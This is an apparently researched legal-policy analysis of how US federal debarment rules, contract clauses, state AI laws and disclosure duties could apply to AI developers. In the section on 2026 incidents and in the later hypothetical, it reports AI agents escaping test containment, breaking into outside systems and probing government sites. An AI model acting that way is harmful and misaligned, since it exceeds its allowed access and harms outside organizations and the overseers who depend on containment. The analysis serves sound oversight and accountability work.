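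The dispute began with a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for federal judges that the Academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang 2026) reports that after 27 Republican state attorneys general criticized the chapter in January, the Center removed it from its online manual, but the Academies kept it on their own website. The authors defended their peer review as rigorous. In May, 11 Republican members of Congress said the White House should investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies. They alleged that the chapter violated "Gold Standard Science", the administration's name for its research standards, and that the chapter's authors and funders had conflicts of interest. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, soon signaled interest.

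In a July 19 post, Trump called the manuals "fraudulent, biased, and misleading" and wrote, "I hereby order Federal Suspension and Debarment Officials to review this conduct." The post came days after the Academies published a separate report on linking extreme weather to climate change. The Western Journal's *'Fraudulent, Biased And Misleading'*, which reproduces most of the post, also quotes his closing complaint that taxpayers should not fund "Climate Fraud". According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Lashes Out at National Academies of Sciences Over Climate Guide*, he identified no specific claim he disputed and gave no example of wrongdoing by the researchers.

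The post did not exclude the Academies. Their existing contracts could continue, so Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026), a critical article on a law blog, overstated the immediate effect when it described the possible result as the loss of all federal support. How soon the Academies lost new contracts and grants would depend on whether an official proposed debarment under the FAR or under the nonprocurement rule.

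An official would first have to find a cause for suspension or debarment. Trump used the word "fraudulent", but debarment for fraud requires a conviction or civil judgment, and the reporting on the dispute mentions neither. The official could try to suspend the Academies on adequate evidence of fraud in connection with a public contract, or could rely on the catch-all cause. A disagreement about climate science would be weak support for either approach. Proof that the Academies deliberately concealed a conflict of interest from an agency paying for the work would be much stronger.

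The president's words create a further problem, even if an official finds real evidence. An agency's debarring official is supposed to decide independently whether exclusion is in the government's interest, but works in an executive branch that the president controls. David Robbins, a lawyer and former acting debarring official for the Air Force, said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that "it gets complicated when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion," or with something people could misread as one.

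An official ordered to review the Academies' conduct would not have to debar them and could honestly close the case. If the official did debar them, the Academies could cite the post as evidence that the official had not kept an open mind and that the real purpose was punishment. Similarly, a president who publicly demanded an AI developer's exclusion could weaken a well-supported case against it.

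The Academies might also argue that the government was retaliating against protected speech. A judge's comments in the litigation over Trump's DEI contracting order give that argument some support. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* reports that he said enforcement against a contractor for speech outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation", and that the government's lawyer acknowledged the point. But the judge refused to block the order, and he was not deciding a debarment case. The argument would also be harder to make if the Academies had written the disputed material under a federal contract.

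*In Law360, Trump Debarment Threat Calls for Targeted Defense Plan* (Callen and Robbins, 2026) treats Trump's threat as a departure from the usual process, in which an agency starts the case. It advises targets of such threats to start building a defensive record immediately, because their first steps can affect both the agency's response and any later lawsuit.

Within three weeks of the post, the Academies retreated on the chapter and agreed to review their procedures, while their presidents affirmed their support for climate science, Clark (2026) reported on August 7 in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. In an ordinary case, a debarring official could count a review of procedures as evidence of present responsibility. Here, the Academies made the concession without any public finding of wrongdoing. The threat may not have been the only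 reason, because they had been under pressure over the chapter since January.

Political pressure continued after the concession. In the House Oversight Committee's *Follow up Letter to NAS President Shubin* (2026), sent on August 27, the committee's chairman accused the National Academy of Sciences of trying to protect funding for "activist climate research", citing internal documents about how it had financed an earlier climate study. Searches of news coverage through November 2026 found no notice excluding the Academies and no lawsuit by them, so no court appears to have decided whether a president can begin a debarment review in this way.

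## Could breaking a voluntary safety framework be cause for debarment?

Breaking a voluntary safety framework would probably not be enough for debarment on its own. The grounds for debarment would be much stronger if the developer had lied to the government about the framework, or had deliberately violated a contract that required it to follow the framework. State laws that require developers to keep their published commitments could also strengthen those grounds, mainly after a state has won or settled a case.

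A developer's framework might promise that outside experts will test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the developer releases a model without those tests because a competitor is about to launch a rival product, whether a suspending and debarring official could act depends largely on what the developer had told the government and what its contracts required.

### If no contract mentions the framework

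Two causes for debarment in the FAR may be broad enough to apply. One is an "offense indicating a lack of business integrity or business honesty", and the other is any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects a contractor's present responsibility. The Congressional Research Service (2012) calls both "catch-all" provisions, but they require different proof.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.406-2 Causes for debarment* requires a conviction or civil judgment to debar the developer under the offense provision. Skipping a test that no law required is not an offense, so prosecutors would have nothing to charge. Suspending the developer instead would not avoid this problem, because suspension requires less evidence but still requires evidence of an offense.

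A consumer protection case might produce a civil judgment that could support debarment. If the developer had advertised tests it never ran, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A court judgment or settlement over the deception could count as a civil judgment under the FAR. But the FTC resolves many cases through its own administrative orders, which do not count because no court issues them. Even with a judgment, the debarring official would have to argue that civil deception is an "offense" and that it seriously and directly affects the developer's present responsibility.

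The FAR also lists "unfair trade practices" as a cause for debarment, but an ordinary FTC case over misleading safety claims would not qualify. *Subpart 9.4* limits the term to three things: violations of section 337 of the Tariff Act, as determined by the International Trade Commission; violations of certain international export control agreements, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce; and knowingly false certifications about the foreign content of supplies.

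That leaves the "serious or compelling" provision, which requires no conviction. The official would have to show that the breach makes the developer untrustworthy as a contractor now. The argument for using it is that agencies cannot test every model and have to rely partly on the developer's own controls. A company that abandons those controls when a competitor is about to launch might also abandon safeguards that a contract requires. The provision's wording is also deliberately open-ended, so it could apply even though the FAR's list does not mention AI.

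The developer would have good arguments against debarment. It wrote the promise itself, nobody paid for it, and it could have withdrawn it the day before the release. The other causes in the list mostly concern crime, dishonesty and failures on public contracts, and courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The developer could also claim unfair surprise, because *Gonzalez v. Freeman* required the government to publish standards for exclusion, and the FAR contains no warning that missing a voluntary commitment could make a company ineligible.

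These answers should usually prevail when the lapse was honest. If the developer announced that it had skipped the tests and completed them two weeks later, the official would have little reason to think it would deceive a customer. The case for debarment would be stronger if executives knew about the missing tests, told employees to keep quiet, and kept supplying the model to agencies that handle sensitive data. The official could then cite dishonesty by senior people and a specific risk to the government, both of which bear on present responsibility whether or not the framework was binding.

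### If the developer lied to the government

Suppose the developer bids for a federal contract and states in its proposal that outside experts tested the model, when none had. The framework is still voluntary, but the developer has made a false statement to win public money.

As in the billing example, the official could suspend the developer on adequate evidence of fraud but could not debar it for fraud without a conviction or civil judgment. To debar it without either, the official would again fall back on the "serious or compelling" provision. Debarment would be much easier to justify than in a case about the missing tests alone, because the FAR treats honesty toward the government as central to responsibility.

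The official could also debar the developer for nondisclosure if one of its principals, such as a senior executive, learned that the proposal was fraudulent and knowingly failed to disclose credible evidence of the fraud. The duty to disclose lasts until three years after final payment on the contract.

The official would need to separate statements of fact from promises. "Outside experts tested this model" was either true or false when the developer wrote it. If the developer instead wrote "Outside experts will test our models" and no tests followed, the government would have to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise. Safety frameworks consist largely of promises, so a false statement is harder to prove when a bid merely attaches the framework than when it describes completed tests. A false claim on the developer's website is also harder to use against it, unless an agency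 relied on the claim.

The same distinction applies to the White House accord of September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. Failing to hire the auditor would break a promise to the president, which may hurt a company politically but is not a listed cause for debarment. An official could, however, investigate a company for making a false statement if it told the White House that its auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had not.

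### If a contract includes safety terms

A contract can turn a voluntary commitment into an obligation. If an agency's contract required outside testing before each model update, skipping the tests would violate the contract, and a serious violation is a cause for debarment. One missed test would more likely lead the agency to demand a correction or end the contract, but a deliberate or repeated failure could justify debarment.

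GSA's new contract clause for AI is a current example of federal safety terms, though it was not designed to enforce developers' frameworks. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft circulated in March, gave contractors seven days to report any change to an AI service that materially weakened its safety guardrails in ways affecting lawful use. It let the government run its own automated tests of the system, including safety tests, and suspend use until the contractor fixed any problems. It also required contractors to hand over existing documentation on request, including system cards, in which developers publish how they tested a model and what they found.

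The draft terms mainly ensured that the government would learn when a developer weakened its guardrails. A developer that did so repeatedly and deliberately failed to report it would have willfully failed to perform, but one that weakened them just as much and sent each notice on time would have met its reporting duty, even if it had broken its own framework.

GSA's draft AI clause restricted safeguards by prohibiting an AI system from refusing a government request on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although it did not require the vendor to retrain the model. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, an analysis by the law firm Burr & Forman, interprets this prohibition as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and concludes that a vendor's guardrails could not block lawful government tasks.

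This could put a developer at risk of debarment for keeping a safety commitment. Suppose its framework tells it to block detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, and a federal laboratory has a lawful reason to ask them. Enforcing the block through a filter outside the model could breach the contract, and after repeated breaches an official could cite a history of failure to perform. A refusal that came from the model's training would be easier to defend because the draft did not require retraining.

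GSA revised the clause in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) reports that the revision kept the ban on refusals and the seven-day notice. But it narrowed the government's license to use the system from any lawful purpose to the purposes of the particular contract, which would presumably reduce the number of conflicts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause. A contractor that ignored such a notice would find it hard to claim later that its failure was accidental.

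The final clause took effect as a class deviation on October 19, 2026. It applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and will handle government data. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced detailed requirements for political neutrality with a duty to make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually learning of it, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A developer that knowingly missed that deadline would commit a second violation.

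The final clause also overrides any conflicting contractor policy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A safety framework is a contractor policy, so if it conflicts with the clause, the developer has to follow the clause on that contract or turn the work down. An agency that wants to hold a developer to its framework would have to add the relevant commitments as separate contract requirements and check that they do not contradict the clause.

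When the government buys a model through a reseller, it is harder to tell who failed to perform. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be responsible for meeting the requirements even when they do not control the model. Software companies had objected to this over the summer. Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its products, called the assumption behind it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The FAR's cause for debarment covers violations of subcontracts as well as contracts, so an official could pursue the developer if its subcontract contained the term it broke. Otherwise, the reseller might face the consequences of a decision it had no part in.

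The government could take a more direct route and name breach of a safety clause as a cause for debarment, as it did for the DEI clause. Less than a month after the president's order, Koses (2026), in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, told GSA staff to put the DEI clause in new contracts. That clause also describes compliance as "material" to the government's payment decisions, which could help the government sue violators for fraud. An administration that wanted to do the same for AI safety could do so in about a month. But the next administration could withdraw the safety clause almost as quickly, and an official would still have to decide whether a particular violation made exclusion necessary.

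### If state law requires the developer to follow its framework

California has made safety frameworks partly compulsory. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a framework and comply with it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also provide for developers to publish and follow frameworks. The incident reports that these laws require are a separate source of evidence.

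In the running example, the developer that skipped its cyberattack tests would now have broken California law if the framework it published there included those tests. If it had published a separate document to satisfy the state, the official would have to check which document contained the promise to run them.

If a state won its case against a developer or settled it in court, the debarring official could have the civil judgment needed to argue that the violation was an offense showing a lack of business integrity. The argument would be reasonable if the developer had lied about its compliance, but weak if it had published a revised framework a week late.

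State findings could also support a suspension before any judgment. Under Subpart 9.4, a state body's official findings on factual or legal matters count as adequate evidence. A formal state finding that a developer had deceived the public about its tests could therefore save a federal official much of the fact-finding. A complaint by the attorney general would not be enough by itself, because it contains only allegations.

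State law also weakens the developer's best defense, that nobody had required it to keep the promise. Still, violating a state law does not automatically make a company ineligible for federal contracts. The official must connect the violation to the federal government's own interests, and an administration that opposes state regulation of AI may not want to.

### How would the 2026 incidents fare?

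An official reviewing an incident would need the version of the framework that was in force at the time. Serious harm does not prove a breach, since an accident can happen even when a developer has kept all its promises. A developer also does not breach its framework by openly changing it before acting under the new version, but a later change cannot excuse an earlier violation.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have ordered it. The attack shows a failure of containment, but before treating it as a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an official would have to identify a specific commitment that OpenAI had broken.

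OpenAI's conduct around the incident may matter more than the break-in. Business Standard reported that Senator Hawley, in a September 9 letter, called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behavior. If he is right, and managers knew of a danger to outsiders and accepted it, an official could treat the incident as evidence of poor judgment by the company's leaders. Under the FAR, one question is whether a contractor's principals tolerated the wrongdoing. If managers had misunderstood the early signs and stopped once they understood them, the case would be much weaker.

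OpenAI disclosed its role in July, published a detailed report in August and paused some of its training for two weeks, all of which count in its favor. Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its account, but a debarring official would mainly ask whether OpenAI had given the government the full results. A company can have legitimate security reasons to keep details out of a public report, but it has much less excuse for withholding them from an official deciding whether to trust it. Given the disclosure and the repairs, an administrative agreement with outside monitoring would be easier to justify than debarment.

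**OpenAI and government websites.** The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. The government has a more direct interest in this episode than in an attack on a private company. An official could also consider the two episodes together, since the FAR treats a pattern of wrongdoing as an aggravating factor. OpenAI again disclosed the episode and paused training and other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. The official would need to know whether the agents had caused any damage, and whether the probing continued after OpenAI had reason to know its containment was unreliable. Continued testing without better safeguards after that point would be the best evidence for exclusion in any of these cases.

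On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests its staff believed were contained, according to Anadolu Agency. The tests dated back to April, and one model released harmful software that ran on 15 systems. The reported cause was misconfiguration, which suggests an accident. An official would still want to know when Anthropic first learned of the breaches, because prompt disclosure to the appropriate agency counts in a contractor's favor under the FAR, and a three-month delay would be long.

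Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. If the fourth breach happened before the new precautions, it adds to the harm but is little evidence of whether they work. A breach afterward would be more worrying, because a company's claim to be presently responsible depends on its reforms working.

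**Anthropic's pause pledge.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change is the weakest of these cases for debarment, though many people would regard it as a more important retreat from safety than a missed test. Anthropic changed the policy openly, and no contract is known to have required the pledge. SB 53 also permits a developer to make material changes to its framework if it publishes them with a justification within 30 days.

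The position would differ if Anthropic had told an agency in a pending bid that it would pause, then changed the policy without correcting the bid. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. The new rules could be evidence of reform, or of the company lowering its standards to match its conduct. An official would have to compare the two versions to decide which.

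No conviction or civil judgment is known to have resulted from any of the accident cases, so an official would have to rely on the "serious or compelling" provision unless further facts emerged, such as a false statement to an agency or a violated contract term. The companies' disclosures also helped the public learn what had happened, and immediately excluding those companies might discourage others from disclosing accidents.

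### Would companies respond by promising less?

If a developer can lose federal business for breaking a promise, it has a reason not to make one. It could delete specific thresholds from its framework, replace "we will" with "we aim to", or publish only what the law requires. The company with the most ambitious framework would then face more legal risk than a careless competitor with a vague one. Officials could end up punishing the candor that makes frameworks useful to outsiders.

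Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge gives this worry some support. No one had threatened to debar the company for keeping or breaking the pledge, and the reported exception concerned competitors. If competition alone can lead a developer to drop a burdensome commitment, adding legal liability would presumably make such commitments rarer. But the same episode shows that companies may also drop promises that no one can enforce. A promise that a company can withdraw whenever it becomes inconvenient may be of little use to an agency.

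The objection is most persuasive against debarring companies for breaking promises that no contract or law required. It is weaker against debarring them for lying, because a developer can avoid that by telling the truth about its tests, without weakening its framework. A rule limited to false statements might make companies more careful about claiming success, but agencies would benefit from that.

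Contract terms and state laws can reduce the disadvantage of making ambitious safety commitments by holding every developer to a minimum. If an agency requires certain tests, a developer cannot avoid them by deleting them from its own framework. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and independent assessments. State laws help less when they largely let developers decide what their frameworks contain, since a company can easily comply with a vague promise.

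An agency that sets demanding minimum safety requirements may get better evidence from the developers that accept them, but it may also have fewer developers to choose from. Will reported that some technology companies warned GSA they might seek federal business outside its contracts if the AI clause became too burdensome. The final clause was narrower in several respects than the draft they had opposed.

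## Would a duty to disclose safety incidents give the sanction evidence to act on?

A disclosure duty would give debarring officials more evidence, but it probably wouldn't lead them to exclude many of the developers that report. Federal contractors have had to report credible evidence of fraud since 2008, and the available figures suggest that agencies rarely exclude contractors that report. The duty matters more for companies that stay silent, because a senior employee's knowing failure to report is itself a cause for debarment. A duty for AI developers could work the same way, but it would need its own definition of an incident, since many AI accidents break no law.

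### Why the government stopped relying on volunteers

In 1986 the Department of Defense invited contractors to report their own potential fraud. In return, they got time to investigate it themselves and some credit if prosecutors became involved. Reports peaked at 58 in one year soon after the program began, but by 2008 the department was receiving fewer than 10 a year, according to Miller (2012) in *The Federal Acquisition Regulation Mandatory Disclosure Rule Program*. Miller was then inspector general of the General Services Administration, the independent official who investigates fraud and waste at the agency.

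The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, also found that contractors rarely volunteered reports. In 2004 it drafted a clause requiring them. By the office's own later assessment, the clause improved both fraud detection and relations with contractors. One contractor representative complained that the office's inspector general had used the clause to investigate employees who left work early.

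In May 2007 the Justice Department asked the White House's procurement policy office to make disclosure mandatory for contractors generally. Opponents replied that the decline in reports might reflect less fraud, or that companies were settling problems directly with contracting officers. The agencies responded that prosecutors were still bringing significant numbers of cases that no contractor had reported, and that nobody had offered specific evidence of the informal disclosures (Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2007-006, Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program*, 2008).

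The first draft exempted commercial products and contracts performed entirely overseas. The Justice Department and several inspectors general objected, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on the exemptions. In June 2008 Congress passed the Close the Contractor Fraud Loophole Act, which removed both exemptions and gave the agencies 180 days to revise the FAR. The final rule took effect that December.

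### What contractors must report

The rule works mainly through a contract clause, FAR 52.203-13. As issued in 2008, it applied to contracts worth more than $5 million and lasting at least 120 days. The contractor must have a written code of business ethics and, in most cases, internal controls to detect misconduct. If it has "credible evidence" of certain violations connected with the contract, it must also make a timely written disclosure to the agency's inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer. The violations covered are federal crimes involving fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest or illegal gratuities, and violations of the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money.

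The draft rule required contractors to disclose when they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a crime had occurred, and contractors feared having to report mere suspicions. The agencies chose "credible evidence" instead to give companies time for a preliminary check. They also rejected a fixed deadline, partly because it would be hard to determine when the period began. Even so, National Law Review describes deciding when evidence has become credible as one of the rule's most challenging aspects.

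A principal's knowing failure to disclose is a separate cause for debarment, and it applies even to contracts without the clause. The agencies wanted officials to read "principal" broadly, so it can include a compliance officer or a director of internal audit. They expected the cause to matter only when the government had discovered a violation some other way and then learned that the company already knew about it. They also thought an official would be unlikely to exclude a company unless a violation had occurred.

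Small businesses and suppliers of commercial products must have a code of conduct and make the disclosures, but they don't need a formal compliance program or internal control system. AI models are usually commercial products, so a developer may have to report fraud it knows about without having to run the system most likely to uncover it.

### What happened to companies that reported?

The agencies predicted 284 disclosures a year. That figure is hard to check because there is no central database, as former Air Force debarring official David Robbins explained in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Crowell & Moring Partner David Robbins on Procurement Fraud Mandatory Disclosure*. The available figures come from individual inspectors general.

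The Defense Department's inspector general received 56 disclosures in roughly the first eight months, according to Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office* (2009). Most ended in administrative action such as billing adjustments, and the office referred fewer than 10 to investigators. At GSA, Miller counted 59 disclosures by the end of May 2012. His office had referred one to the Justice Department for possible litigation and none for suspension or debarment. But 35 were still open, and one company that had disclosed faced suspension in connection with an indictment on related facts.

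*Inspector General Oversight of U.S. General Services Administration Contracts*, by the GSA Office of Inspector General, reports that the program had produced more than 150 disclosures and $170 million in recoveries by about 2017. Capaccio's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste* puts the Pentagon's recoveries over the first decade at about $200 million. In one of his examples, the defense contractor Sierra Nevada disclosed possible overpayments in 2012 and later estimated them at $6 million. In 2017 it agreed to pay $14.7 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly misclassified costs. Reporting did not protect the company from a penalty, but Capaccio mentions no exclusion from government contracts.

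These figures suggest that a company that reports runs little risk of exclusion. They don't show how many companies didn't report, or how many the government debarred for staying silent.

The early disclosure numbers look modest. The Pentagon's 56 disclosures work out to about 84 a year, and GSA's 59 to about 17. Before the rule took effect, several commenters had predicted that cautious companies would report too much, and some had warned of "a mountain of meaningless legal trivia". Companies may still spend heavily investigating allegations they never report. The agencies estimated that each disclosure would take 60 hours to prepare and review, but they left out the investigation before it. One commenter thought that investigation could cost $1 million to $20 million with outside lawyers. The agencies called the commenter's estimates unsupported.

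### The proposal in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a reporting bill for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that it would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. A covered company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill's notice system reportedly grew out of Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which she introduced in June.

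In each bid, a covered company would describe its security measures and any known or suspected material incident affecting the security of its models, such as theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. It would recertify this information at least every 90 days. If it learned of anything that posed an acute national security risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

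Recertification could be more useful to a debarring official than the 72-hour notice, because a company that hides an incident would eventually have to sign a false statement to its customer. The official can treat that statement as dishonesty without first deciding how serious the incident was. If the company made it to win or keep a contract, it might also violate the False Claims Act.

The bill deals mainly with threats to the models, such as spying and theft, and less with what the models might do. A model that broke into an outside network during a test might qualify as an acute national security risk, but a skipped safety test probably would not. A developer that sold only to civilian agencies would have no duty to report. The Vanguard USA's account of the bill mentions no penalty for failing to give notice.

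Congress could instead require contractors to provide information before a sale. A June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from buying goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first supplied an AI bill of materials. A contractor that refused would lose the contract without a debarment proceeding.

### What would an AI duty need to specify?

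In 2008 the agencies declined an inspector general's suggestion to add safety issues to the disclosure rule, saying those issues were outside its scope. The Pentagon has since begun accepting some disclosures related to safety. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Contractor Disclosure Program*, contractors may use the program to report suspected counterfeit or nonconforming parts, which can endanger people even when the contractor has not been dishonest.

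The table compares the two existing designs with one possible duty for AI developers.

| | 2008 disclosure rule | S. 5601 | Possible AI incident duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Listed crimes and False Claims Act violations; the debarment cause adds significant overpayments | Material security incidents affecting models; anything posing an acute national security risk | A model's unauthorized access to outside systems; theft of or tampering with a model; failure of a safeguard an agency relies on |
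| Trigger | Credible evidence | Known or suspected incident | Credible evidence |
| Clock | "Timely", with no fixed deadline | 72 hours for acute risks; recertification at least every 90 days | 72 hours for a first notice; 30 days for a full report |
| Recipient | Inspector general, with a copy to the contracting officer | Defense Department, which informs Congress of acute risks | Inspector general, with copies to the contracting officer and technical specialists |
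| Result of silence | Possible suspension or debarment if a principal knew | No penalty reported | Breach of contract; possible suspension or debarment if a principal knew |

A disclosure duty has to define reportable events specifically enough for a compliance officer to recognize them. A duty to report every "safety incident" could include each wrong answer from a chatbot. The 2008 rule covers only violations connected with the contractor's government contracts, and a similar limit would leave out the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. The duty could instead cover any model that the developer tests or secures with the same controls as the product it sells to agencies. A failure of those controls would then be relevant to the government's purchase.

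"Credible evidence" is a sensible trigger for disclosure by AI developers because automated monitoring may produce many false alarms. But a developer that kept few records of what its models did would rarely have credible evidence of an incident. A disclosure duty for AI developers should therefore require basic monitoring and a way for engineers to alert senior staff, even though the 2008 rule exempts commercial suppliers from formal internal controls.

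The agencies did not need a fixed deadline for disclosing fraud because the government can often recover its money years later. An uncontrolled AI agent on someone else's network may do more damage every hour. A brief first notice, which the developer could correct later, would let agencies protect themselves before the investigation was complete. The deadline could run from the date a principal received credible evidence, and officials could check that date against the company's internal messages.

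An inspector general is a good recipient because the office is independent of the officials who chose the model and may want to keep using it. However, its staff are mostly auditors, investigators and lawyers, so they would need technical help. Under the 2008 rule, a contractor on a government-wide contract must notify both the agency that placed the affected order and the agency responsible for the underlying contract. If dozens of agencies had ordered the same model through OneGov, a developer might have to send dozens of notices in three days. It would be simpler to notify GSA's inspector general, who could alert the rest.

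### From discovery to report

Suppose a developer sells a coding model to agencies through GSA and is testing a newer version for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On Monday night, monitoring software flags traffic leaving the test network. An engineer checks the logs the next morning and finds that the model guessed a password and logged in to a server at an accounting firm. At noon on Tuesday she tells the head of security, who counts as a principal. The company now has until noon on Friday to report.

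The developer stops the test and warns the accounting firm that afternoon. On Thursday it sends GSA's inspector general a one-page notice explaining what happened, whether the access has ended and whether agencies use a model tested behind the same controls. In the notice, it also discloses that it does not yet know how the model got out of the test network.

The company files the full report within 30 days. GSA's form for fraud disclosures already covers much of what the report would need, including when the incident began, when the company learned of it, the evidence, the people involved and the corrective action. The company adds the relevant logs and explains that an engineer had left a network connection open. The inspector general's staff confirm the repair with technical specialists and close the case.

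Now suppose the head of security tells the engineer to keep quiet, and the accounting firm traces the login to the developer two months later. The engineer's message shows when a principal knew, and the company filed no notice, so the official no longer has to decide whether one open connection makes the developer untrustworthy. If the head of security also knew of the duty to report, the official would have strong evidence of knowing concealment.

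### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Fraud was illegal long before the 2008 disclosure rule, so the rule only had to add a duty to report it. Contractors could also look to years of court decisions on what counts as a false claim. When a model escapes from a badly configured test, there may be no crime to report, because computer crime laws generally require someone to have intended the unauthorized access.

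This makes it harder to exclude a developer for failing to report an incident. In 2008 the agencies doubted that officials would exclude a company for nondisclosure without an underlying violation, and many AI accidents would involve no violation. A contract clause requiring the report would largely solve the problem. Without one, an official would need a new cause in the FAR or would have to rely on the catch-all cause. The agencies maintained in 2008 that they could have required disclosure without a new statute, though by then Congress had passed one. Developers might also object to a disclosure requirement on First Amendment grounds, as contractors did to the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces rule.

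The government would also have fewer ways to discover what a developer had hidden. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, and several commenters in 2008 said contractors reported fraud partly to avoid such suits. An engineer who knew of a concealed AI accident could not bring such a suit unless the developer had also made a false claim for payment. Regular certifications like those in S. 5601 would help, because a false certification might support a suit.

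The threat of exclusion could also make reports less candid. The 2008 rule partly addresses this by letting companies withhold legally privileged material while requiring them to disclose the facts. The government also promises to treat marked information as confidential as far as the law allows. A House subcommittee's plan for a Pentagon AI incident program similarly includes protected disclosures, though *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes other details as vague. An AI rule could also state that a prompt, complete report is never itself a cause for debarment. Officials could still act on serious misconduct that the report revealed, so a developer with something serious to hide would be tempted to say nothing.

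## How far does an exclusion reach beyond the company named?

When an official excludes a company, the exclusion covers every part of that company and nearly all of its new federal business, but it has only limited reach into the supply chain. Sister companies stay eligible unless the official names them too. Agencies might even still be able to buy an excluded AI developer's models through a cloud company, because the FAR lets contractors buy off-the-shelf items from excluded suppliers.

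### Divisions and affiliates

A debarment covers every division of a company by default. But an official who distrusted Google's AI models and not its email could in principle limit the debarment to the models.

A debarment does not automatically cover affiliates, the separate companies in the same corporate group. Under *Subpart 9.4*, two companies are affiliates if one can control the other, or if a third party can control both. Shared managers, owners, employees or facilities can be evidence of control. The official can extend a debarment to an affiliate only by naming it, sending it written notice and giving it an opportunity to respond. This provision is now at FAR 9.406-1(c), though older cases cite it as 9.406-1(b).

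An agency can exclude a company's affiliate even if the affiliate has done nothing wrong. Sacilotto cites *Agility Defense & Government Services v. Department of Defense* (2013), in which a federal appeals court held that an agency could suspend companies solely because they were affiliates of an indicted contractor. "The present responsibility of an affiliate is irrelevant," the court wrote. This rule is hard to reconcile with the principle that exclusion depends on whether the government can trust a company now. The practical justification is that the owners of an excluded company could otherwise move its federal work to a sister company with a clean record.

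The people behind a debarred company could also try starting a new one. If the new business has similar owners, managers or principal employees, the FAR treats that as evidence of control, and the debarring official can name it in the debarment too.

Corporate structure can affect how far a debarment reaches. If xAI operates as a division of SpaceX, the contractor is SpaceX, and a debarment would cover rocket launches as well as chatbots unless the official limited it. If xAI is a separate subsidiary, an official could debar it and leave SpaceX eligible by not naming the parent. A company that holds a minority stake in a developer, without the power to control it, would not be an affiliate.

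### Can an official hold a company responsible for its employees, or the reverse?

FAR 9.406-5 lets an official impute misconduct, which means treating one party's conduct as another's. If an employee commits fraud or other seriously improper conduct while doing the company's work, the official may impute it to the company. The official may also impute the conduct if the company knew of it and went along with it, and accepting the benefits is evidence that the company did. A developer could therefore face debarment if its head of testing invented results to win a contract, even if no one else knew.

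An official can also impute a developer's misconduct to an executive who took part in it, knew of it or had reason to know of it. An excluded executive who moved to another developer could not represent the new employer in dealings with the government. That prospect may deter senior staff more than the loss of some of the company's sales would.

Partners in a joint venture face a similar risk. If two developers build a system together for an agency and one of them falsifies its tests on the venture's behalf, the official may impute the fraud to the other.

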